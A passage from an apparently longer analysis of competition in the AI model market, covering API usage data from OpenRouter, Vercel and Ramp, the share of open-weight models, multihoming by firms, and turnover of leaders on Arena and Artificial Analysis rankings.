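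Bundling an assistant with popular products gets people to try it, but the results after that vary widely. Google controlled Search and Android throughout 2023 and 2024, yet Gemini still had only about 6 percent of chatbot visits in early 2025. Its growth since then must have had another cause, either harder promotion by Google or a better product, and the share figures can't separate the two. The time each visitor spends on Gemini's site more than doubled, which notifications alone would be unlikely to produce. Microsoft is the clearest example of the limits of distribution. It had Windows, Office and early access to OpenAI's best models, yet the number of Americans using its Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31 percent in the year to May 2026. Meta AI, which Meta promotes inside its own social apps, grew faster than any other major assistant over the same period.

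Whether distribution creates a lasting niche depends on who owns the product where people use the model. Google will not run its own search page on a rival's model, so Gemini will be used there for as long as the page makes money, even if a competitor's model is better. This protects the Gemini lineage from exclusion even if it has the same strengths as its rivals. Its position is more like that of the population restocked from outside than that of *P. bursaria* living on its yeast.

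When a default position is for sale, use tends to concentrate in whichever lineage has the most money behind it, because only one model can be the default behind Siri and the bidder that wins Apple's contract can also bid for Samsung's. These deals also make large reversals possible. If Apple moved its contract to another developer, a large part of the consumer market could change lineage in one software update, without any of those users deciding to switch.

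## The market for access to models

Businesses that build language models into their products usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. They pay by the token. A bill can include prompt tokens for the text sent, completion tokens for the text the model writes, reasoning tokens for its intermediate working, and discounted cached tokens for repeated prompt text. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that completion tokens typically cost about three times as much as prompt tokens.

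Creators such as Anthropic and Google train the models, and hosts run them on large clusters of chips. Any host can offer an open-weight model, but it needs a contract with the creator to offer a closed one. Aggregators resell access to many creators' models through one connection, so a customer can move to another lineage with little technical work. If models were interchangeable, these customers should switch to a cheaper lineage even faster than consumers do.

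### What OpenRouter records and misses

OpenRouter is the leading aggregator and charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credit. Its *LLM Rankings* order models by the number of tokens they process. Developers rarely publish figures that can be compared across companies, so much of the research on this market uses OpenRouter's data.

OpenRouter carries a small part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) notes that the platform's rankings omit developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that firms run themselves, and consumer apps. Fradkin estimated in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that customers were spending just over $200,000 a day through OpenRouter in April 2025, or roughly $75 million a year. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put business spending on API access at $8.4 billion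 by the middle of that year, which would make OpenRouter's share about 1 percent.

OpenRouter and the market around it have both grown enormously. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, or about 30 trillion a day. That same month, Lambert (2026) reported in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day from customized models alone. Lambert, who builds a public dashboard of such figures, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

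OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young companies building apps, and programming made up nearly half of their tokens in late 2025. The data vendor YipitData found that OpenRouter's users moved to cheaper models far faster than other customer groups. Customers in the market as a whole therefore probably switch models more slowly than those on OpenRouter.

Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by also using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for some of the same questions. The records cover each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but during those years they could buy few closed models other than OpenAI's. The researchers collected OpenRouter's prices for July 2023 to December 2025, and its daily usage for January to December 2025, from current and archived versions of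 its web pages. To compare quality, they used an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages eight benchmarks. The index covers 49 percent of the models on OpenRouter but 87 percent of the tokens.

Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. A later version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), uses only the OpenRouter data and keeps the main findings on prices, turnover and differences between models.

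### New versions and new leaders

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60 percent of its tokens that month. The same ten processed about 30 percent in September, and none of them was on the market in February. A model typically kept first place for only a few months.

Some of this turnover happened inside a single lineage. Anthropic led in programming throughout, but the top model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to Claude 4 and 4.5, each time soon after the new release.

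The leading lineage also changed. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens in early 2025, Google then rose to just above 40 percent with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. None of the former leaders disappeared. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reached 20 percent in mid-2025 and then fell back.

By November 2026 DeepSeek had the two most popular models on OpenRouter, V4.1-Flash-1017 and V4.1-Flash. Together they processed 80 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, or 38 percent. OpenRouter's weekly total had grown 29-fold in a year, from 7.18 trillion.

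The platform's leading lineage could change this often even if each use had a settled favorite, because the mix of uses changes too. Demirer and colleagues therefore calculated the HHI for twelve categories of use and for all use combined. Translation scored nearly 0.8, equivalent to about 1.25 equal-sized lineages, while programming, health and marketing scored between 0.3 and 0.5, equivalent to two or three. The index for all use was clearly lower, which can happen only if different lineages lead in different categories, as they would at any one moment in a partitioned market.

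The market was not stably partitioned by category, because the  leaders changed. Llama and OpenAI models each led some categories early in the period, but Google led just over half by the end, and Anthropic lost the lead in programming to xAI. A category can also look concentrated because one large app sends most of its requests, especially if the category is small, as translation is.

The study also found that the HHI within a category was about the same whether calculated by model or by creator. This suggests that each important creator has just one widely used model in a category, and that a new version soon replaces the old one. The authors inferred instead that the models used in a category often come from the same creator, but if one creator had several popular models there, the HHI would be higher when calculated by creator.

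### What a new release displaces

Fradkin studied three releases in early 2025 to see whose customers the new models took, and the larger study extended this to six on OpenRouter. For each release, the larger study plotted the daily tokens of the new model and of the five most popular existing models, from about 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. If the new model took customers from an existing one, the existing model's line should bend downwards.

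Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 on February 24, 2025. Use of Sonnet 3.5 immediately fell by nearly as many tokens as the new version gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little. Sonnet 4 then displaced Sonnet 3.7 in the same way, though many customers stayed with 3.7. Anthropic charged almost the same price for Sonnet 4 and 3.7, so these customers must have valued something in the older version that benchmarks didn't measure, or had not yet had time to switch.

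Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on February 5, 2025, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Its token use soon overtook that of every model Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not fall at the time. Total use of OpenRouter rose roughly in step with use of the new model. Gemini 2.5 Flash also grew without visibly displacing other models. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, yet use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the best programming model of the time, continued on its earlier trend.

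These results resemble the condition for coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra equations, which is that each competitor limits itself more than it limits the other. For each token a new Sonnet gained, an older Sonnet lost about one and other lineages lost almost none. Demirer and colleagues explain this in terms from industrial economics. Models are vertically differentiated when everyone agrees which is better, and horizontally differentiated when customers facing the same prices prefer different ones. On their account, Sonnet versions differ vertically from one another and horizontally from other companies' models.

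The Claude releases are weak evidence about coexistence, though. In the equations, a competitor's effect on its rival depends on the competitor's total population. Sonnet 3.7 gained about as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 lost, so Anthropic's total hardly changed, and the switch would have had little effect on rivals even if they had been competing for exactly the same customers. The episode does show that few OpenAI or Google customers moved to a better Claude within three weeks.

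Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 are more informative because they greatly increased their lineages' totals. But daily use of OpenRouter also grew, from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. A lineage could therefore lose potential customers while its own use kept rising, as in the first days of Gause's mixed tubes, when food was still plentiful. Market shares give a different impression from token counts. Demirer and colleagues write that xAI took substantial market share from Google and Anthropic after launching Grok Code Fast 1. However, the model was free in the popular coding app Roo Code, which may have created some of the new demand.

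The launches of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were only 19 days apart, so each falls inside the other's 20-day window. Fradkin's method assumes that nothing else important happened in the market around a release, which is clearly false for these two. A similar problem could arise when a large app joins OpenRouter or when an app changes its default model, since thousands of its users may then switch without choosing to.

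Twenty days may also be too short to see substitution, because firms tune their prompts and software to a particular model and need time to test another. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rival's use dropped suddenly, but growth in the use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 levelled off. The paper reports no clear break at the launch and therefore no clear substitution, but gradual switching in a growing market would produce the same curves.

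Comparing the same two lineages on price and quality gives better evidence of horizontal differentiation. In April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million prompt tokens and scored 72.9 percent on a programming benchmark. Sonnet 3.7 cost $3 and scored 60.4 percent without its reasoning mode, yet customers used it more. Perhaps it wrote better code in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or worked better with popular coding tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was only weeks old, and Google had at first limited how much developers could use it.

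Displacement between lineages was easier to see in 2026. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, publishes monthly figures from its aggregator, AI Gateway. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that Google's share of tokens from personal-assistant apps fell by more than half in July 2026, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Unless personal-assistant use of the gateway more than doubled that month, Google lost tokens as well as share. Cheap Gemini models had grown in 2025 without visibly displacing other models, but they were evidently vulnerable to a cheaper model aimed at the same work.

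### Cheap models that most customers did not choose

Open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score and similar features, according to Demirer and colleagues. In their regression, being open-weight lowers the natural logarithm of a model's price by about 2, which puts the price at e⁻², or roughly 13 percent, of a comparable closed model's. They round the discount to 90 percent elsewhere in the study.

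Competition between hosts helps explain the discount. In late 2025, at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models, while most closed models had only one seller. The weekly chance of a price change, weighted by tokens, was 10.5 percent for open-weight models and 0.9 percent for closed ones.

Even so, hosts charge very different prices for the same weights, and the cheapest does not take all the business, although Bertrand's argument about identical products predicts that it would. The study estimates that a host that cuts its price by 1 percent gains only about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of that gain may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host for the customer partly by price. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they handle data, so customers evidently don't treat the same model from different hosts as the same product.

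Many customers also did not need the most capable models. On an index from 0 to 1, the best model scored above 0.7, but the median token in December 2025 came from a model that scored 0.44, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search-engine optimization and $0.17 for translation.

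Open-weight models' share of tokens stayed low, although this demand below the frontier ought to have suited them. The published figures for 2025 look inconsistent. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30 percent, but their weekly series rises from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August before returning to 25 percent in December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about a third in late 2025 and describes roughly 30 percent as an equilibrium. OpenRouter, which gains when customers want access to many models, produced that study with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

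The two accounts are closer than they seem. Aubakirova and colleagues give yearly averages of 13.0 percent for Chinese open-weight models and 13.7 percent for other open-weight models, about 27 percent in all. They also mention weeks in which Chinese open-weight models alone had nearly 30 percent, so a peak above 40 percent in August is plausible. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, found an open-weight share of 25 percent for the six months to February 2026. It left out models that never reached the weekly top 30, which may have lowered that share slightly.

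The open-weight share of tokens later rose above its equilibrium of 30 percent. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows the share on its gateway rising from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that it reached 56 percent in August. Open-weight models reached a majority earlier on OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put their share at 69 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model. Tunguz is a venture capitalist and so has an interest in showing that young companies can challenge the largest developers.

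| Source | Platform and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter, January, August and December 2025 | 25%, 45%, 25% | not given |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter, average for the year to November 2025 | about 27% | not given |
| Lisk | OpenRouter, August 2025 to February 2026 | 25% | not given |
| Vercel | AI Gateway, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
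| Vercel | AI Gateway, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Kitson | AI Gateway, August 2026 | 56% | not given |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | 69% | not given |

Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many customers passed up a 90 percent discount on open-weight models before 2026. The benchmark index may miss real differences in quality, or customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poor support. Closed developers also sold cheap models of their own, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop in the open-weight share after August 2025 to closed models such as Grok Code Fast 1. Some open-weight use also went uncounted, because firms that run small models on their own machines don't appear in an aggregator's records.

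The choice of model also depends on the value of the task. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a theoretical model in which customers with low-value tasks move to a cheap open-weight alternative, while those with high-value tasks keep paying for premium models. For a lawyer reviewing a contract, for example, getting one clause wrong would cost more than the 50 cents saved by using a cheaper model.

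Lisk looked for such a division in how customers on OpenRouter responded to prices. Lisk estimates that when a product's price rises by 10 percent, use of another product in the same group (open-weight or closed) rises by about 1.3 percent on average, and use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1 percent. Substitution was about 15 times as strong within groups as between them.

The exact ratio depends heavily on Lisk's methods and assumptions. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk had to combine each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices change whenever customers shift between the models in them. Lisk also assumed that half of the market lay outside OpenRouter. If the share were 60 percent, the ratio would be over 50, and at two-thirds the model breaks down. Lisk assumed the division into open and closed from the start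 and did not test whether dividing products by price or by lineage would fit better.

Events after Lisk's sample ended suggest that customers switched between closed and open-weight models more readily in response to new products than to small price changes. On Vercel's gateway, Google's closed models lost business to DeepSeek's open-weight ones. *The Substitution Wave in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) names Coinbase, Lindy, Harvey and Cursor as companies that were replacing expensive closed models with open-weight ones. These are a few examples chosen by an investor, so they are weak evidence of how common such switching is, but they show that some serious businesses were willing to do it.

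Most spending still goes to closed lineages. Open-weight models had 29 percent of Vercel's tokens in June 2026 but less than 4 percent of spending, so their tokens cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as closed models' tokens. In July that price ratio rose to more than a sixth. These averages don't adjust for quality, and the discount is smaller among the best models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that in September the best open-weight model was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much.

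Anthropic had 32 percent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but 61 percent of spending, so the effective number of lineages by spending was at most 2.7. By tokens it was between 3.9 and 4.9. Tokens are a better guide to which models do most of the processing, while spending is a better guide to which developers can pay for their next model.

### One model or several

Aubakirova and colleagues argue that open-weight and closed models "complement each other within a multi-model stack", meaning that developers combine several models and give each the work that suits it. If so, multihoming would be a form of partitioning inside each firm. But they infer this combined use from open-weight and closed models' shares of total use, which would be the same if half of the customers used only closed models and the other half used only open-weight ones.

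In the Azure data, which follow individual firms, the proportion of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms concentrated more than 90 percent of their use on one model, but a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most multihoming is experimentation.

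That finding counts against the claim about complementary models, but it is weaker evidence about lineages. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm with two models there was often using two versions of GPT. A firm that bought GPT from Azure and Claude from Amazon would have appeared to use only one model.

Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code and the chat apps SillyTavern and Shapes each used models from different developers. An app's total combines the choices of many people, each of whom may use only one model, but several lineages can still reach customers through the same app.

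Multihoming also increases with customer size. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that single-model setups dominate among the gateway's smallest customers, while most apps with over a million requests use 11 or more models. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. These figures are probably well above those for the whole market, because customers choose an aggregator when they want several models, and Vercel profits when they do. The figures also don't measure how much each model is used, so an app that sends 95 percent of its requests to one model and the rest to 29 others would count as using 30.

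The OpenRouter–a16z study also grouped each model's users by the month they started and tracked how many remained active. Most left quickly, but about 40 percent of those who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in month five, a far higher share than among people who started later. The study attributes this difference to customers building their software around the first model that solves their problem.

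If that is right, it would be a small-scale version of founder control. But the study doesn't test this explanation against simpler ones. People who try a model in its first weeks may be keener or more skilled than those who come later, and would perhaps stay longer with any model. The definition of "active" is also loose, since it includes users who return even once after a long absence and who may have sent nearly everything to another model in the meantime.

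Retention by version is a poor measure of loyalty to a lineage. Someone who moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost, though Anthropic kept the customer. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, which the authors interpret as a sign that they tried alternatives and found DeepSeek suited them better. Their return comes closer to meeting the rarity test than a surge after a new release would, because the product had stayed the same. The study does not show that DeepSeek's overall share recovered as a result.

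### What American businesses pay for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026), Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for AI. The sample is Ramp's customers, not a cross-section of the economy. Payments include both subscriptions and API use, and one employee's subscription counts the same as a contract worth millions. Ramp also sells tools for controlling such spending, so it benefits when AI bills attract attention.

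Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) shows Anthropic's share of customers rising from 16.7 to 30.6 percent in one quarter, while OpenAI's slipped from 36.8 to 35.2 percent. Anthropic took the lead in May, with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By October, 44.8 percent of the businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), written for Ramp. The spring report describes its figures as shares of paying AI customers, but they fit the later series, which counts all businesses.

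OpenAI therefore had a larger share of businesses in October than before Anthropic's surge, partly because many firms added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 52 percent of businesses that used either one used both. The October figures are consistent with this. Only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so given each company's share, at least 28.6 percent must have paid both, which is at least half of those that paid either.

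This overlap alone does not show whether firms use the two lineages for different work. Ramp describes a market with low switching costs and little loyalty. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, to become a third major competitor. SpaceXAI's share of businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 percent.

Ramp's customers used many more tokens in October, but the average price of a token had fallen by 21 percent in a month, so their total spending on AI rose by only 1.65 percent. Budgets may therefore be the first resource in this market to approach a limit. If they stay flat, one developer can gain revenue only at another's expense, and shares of spending will be a much better test of exclusion than they were in 2025. One slow month does not establish this, and some budgets are still growing. Customer-service teams' share of classified AI spending rose from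 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects these teams to prefer fast, cheap models, but the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI still accounted for 69.5 percent of overall spending.

A small group of buyers will largely decide where that money goes. One percent of the businesses in a sample of 85,000, or about 850 firms, provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Most of these firms are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. If they changed supplier together, another lineage could take the lead in revenue with little change in the number of businesses paying each developer.

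## Turnover at the top of capability leaderboards

Most of the text that customers sent through OpenRouter went to models much less capable than the best available, so the most capable model does not automatically win the market. Capability rankings show how far the best model is ahead of its rivals and how long it stays ahead. If one lineage were pulling away, its lead should grow and the leader should change less often.

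### How the rankings work

Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. The ratings use the same kind of scale as chess. In the formula that Arena adopted at its launch, the probability that model 1 beats model 2 is:

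P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

R₁ and R₂ are the two models' ratings, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gaps at the top are far smaller. In the week ending November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a gap of 24 points, the exponent is −0.06 and P, Carbon's expected share of wins against Fable 5.2, is about 0.53. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd and should still win 44 percent of its contests with Carbon.

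Artificial Analysis averages benchmark scores instead of counting votes. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, introduced on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines nine benchmarks and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. More than half of the coding score comes from a test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines benchmark results and has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

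Rankings often differ on which model leads. On November 17, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, the favorite of Arena's voters. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Souissi (2026) noted in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that OpenAI's models generally do better on standardized tests than with voters.

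These disagreements could indicate niches. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that, at release, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index by two points but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three in software engineering. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, five developers each had a model that led at least one of the nine benchmarks. However, nine tests of nearly equal models would produce several winners by chance, and a model's strength in one area helps it coexist with others only if customers choose it for that strength.

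### The leaders since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced its GPT-3.5 at the top in March 2023 and led for about a year. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), by Arena's founders at LMSYS, ranked GPT-4 first based on 27,000 votes. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed the GPT-4 models on Arena in March 2024. By November, the lead was changing within days, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

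The table's Arena leaders for 2026 come from Codesota's *Model arena, by the numbers*, IT之家 and 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis, except those for January, June and early November, which come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* and Souissi. A dash means these sources don't give the size of the lead.

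| Date | Ranking | Leading model | Developer | Lead over the best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arena | GPT-4 | OpenAI | – |
| March 2024 | Arena | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | – |
| November 14, 2024 | Arena | Gemini Exp 1114 | Google | – |
| November 20, 2024 | Arena | ChatGPT-4o | OpenAI | – |
| November 21, 2024 | Arena | Gemini Exp 1121 | Google | – |
| March 4, 2025 | Arena | GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, on the same day | OpenAI, xAI | – |
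| January 2026 | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 1 |
| March 2026 | Arena | A Claude model | Anthropic | – |
| June 7, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.2 |
| July 17, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Early September 2026 | Arena | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – |
| September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tied |
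| September 27, 2026 | Arena | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – |
| October 1, 2026 | Arena | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 16 |
| October 27, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Early November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1 |
| November 17, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – |
| November 22, 2026 | Arena | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 16 |

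Arena's lead passed to a new version at least 11 times, and 8 of those changes also brought a new developer. In 2026, the Intelligence Index had at least 6 changes of leading version and 3 of leading developer, counting Fable 5.1 as the leader during its tie. The true numbers are probably higher because the records have gaps.

Leads on the Intelligence Index were usually about one point. Fable 5 led by four points when it took first place on June 9, but after a run of releases from rivals, its lead had shrunk to one point by July 17 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On Arena, a 16-point lead means winning about 52 percent of contests. With leads this small, any exclusion of rivals from the market should be slow.

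A small lead may also be worth little to customers. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of its score for $1.27 per task.

### How testing and saturated benchmarks affect the order

Some changes of leader may come from how developers use Arena. Singh and colleagues examined two million contests among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They found that developers could test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and academic labs tested none.

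Publishing only the best result from several variants inflates ratings even if every variant is equally good. A measured rating is the model's true strength plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. The highest of several ratings usually includes an error in the model's favor, so on average it is higher than the rating of a single entry. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

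Arena replied that this difference was within the margin of error, that any developer could test variants, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It also disputed the size of the effect, which the paper's simulation puts at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. It put the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

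The overlapping margins of error do not refute the criticism, because selection exploits random error. But Arena is right that new votes reduce the advantage. Its own estimate of the advantage, 11 points, is larger than some gaps between adjacent models. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by two points, according to IT之家, but those models already had about 27,000 and 72,000 votes, so little of any such advantage would have remained. Selective testing better explains November 2024, when Google took the lead twice in eight days, than Google's 16-point lead over other developers in late 2026.

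A developer can also win votes by tuning a variant to please voters. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version the public could download.

Singh and colleagues also complained that data from Arena's contests was shared unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, with no human votes. If the benefit carries over to Arena, developers with many models there gain an advantage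 that helps them stay near the top, which is a mild form of founder control.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy since April 2026, still lets developers test several variants before release. Arena marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release.

When the leading models can answer nearly every question in a benchmark average, their scores bunch together near the maximum and trivial differences decide the order. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps replacing the tests in its average. When it introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50. For version 5, it removed saturated questions from its factual knowledge test, and it left out 30 of 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts.

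Such revisions alone can reorder the ranking. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from October 23, four days before version 5 replaced version 4.3.

| Model | October 23, version 4.3 | October 27, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from second of the four to last, and GPT-6 Astra went from five points behind the leader to one point behind. A change in the lead between versions of the index is therefore poor evidence about the models.

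### How far open-weight models trail

Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall also matters because it is the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot released its weights on November 4. If the gap between open and closed models is closing, cheap models that anyone can host could eventually replace the closed leaders; otherwise, the closed leaders will always keep the most demanding work.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it, using a version of Artificial Analysis's scores designed for comparisons across years. The lag shows no clear trend across five releases. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

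An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 but 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. The average lag over a whole year must therefore be longer than the lag on release days.

Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate of its was three months and 7 points. The increase is too small to show that the lag is growing, but it does not suggest that the lag is shrinking.

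Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. This fits what happened to Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Developers may have trained their models on public questions or close imitations of them. But version 5 of the index also introduced harder tasks, which could have widened the gap even if every question had been public. Nathan Lambert's *What comes next with open models*, published in Interconnects, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models.

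The studies differ on when open-weight models came closest. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but Raschka's data show one of the longer lags at that point. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on four benchmarks relative to the best result of their own period. Llama 2 scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Some of that convergence could be a ceiling effect, since both later scores are close to 100.

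A lag that stays at a few months for years needs an explanation, because the gap between independent competitors would tend to grow. Followers may be learning from leaders by studying their products and training on their output. The further behind they fall, the more there is to copy, which would help keep the lag stable. Alternatively, both groups may have been increasing their computing power at similar rates. The two explanations could be told apart if the leaders started to hide more of their methods or restrict access to their best models, because only the followers who depend on copying would slow down.

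### Leaving the leading group and returning

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the only developers in the table of leaders, and all four were still releasing strong models in 2026. xAI is the only one that does not reappear in the table after losing the lead. Its Grok 4.5 was six points behind the top model on the Intelligence Index in July.

Google fell behind in 2026 and then took first place. In January its best model was two points behind the leader. In September no Google model was in Artificial Analysis's top six, so Google was at least six points behind. By early November Gemini 4 Carbon was first. Meta followed a similar path, though it has not led. It had no model in the top 13 in June, but by mid-November its Muse Wonder was third on Arena, according to IT之家.

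OpenAI has fallen out of the leading group on Arena but not on the Intelligence Index. Arena's top eight in mid-November were five models from Anthropic, two from Google and one from Meta. Two days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index.

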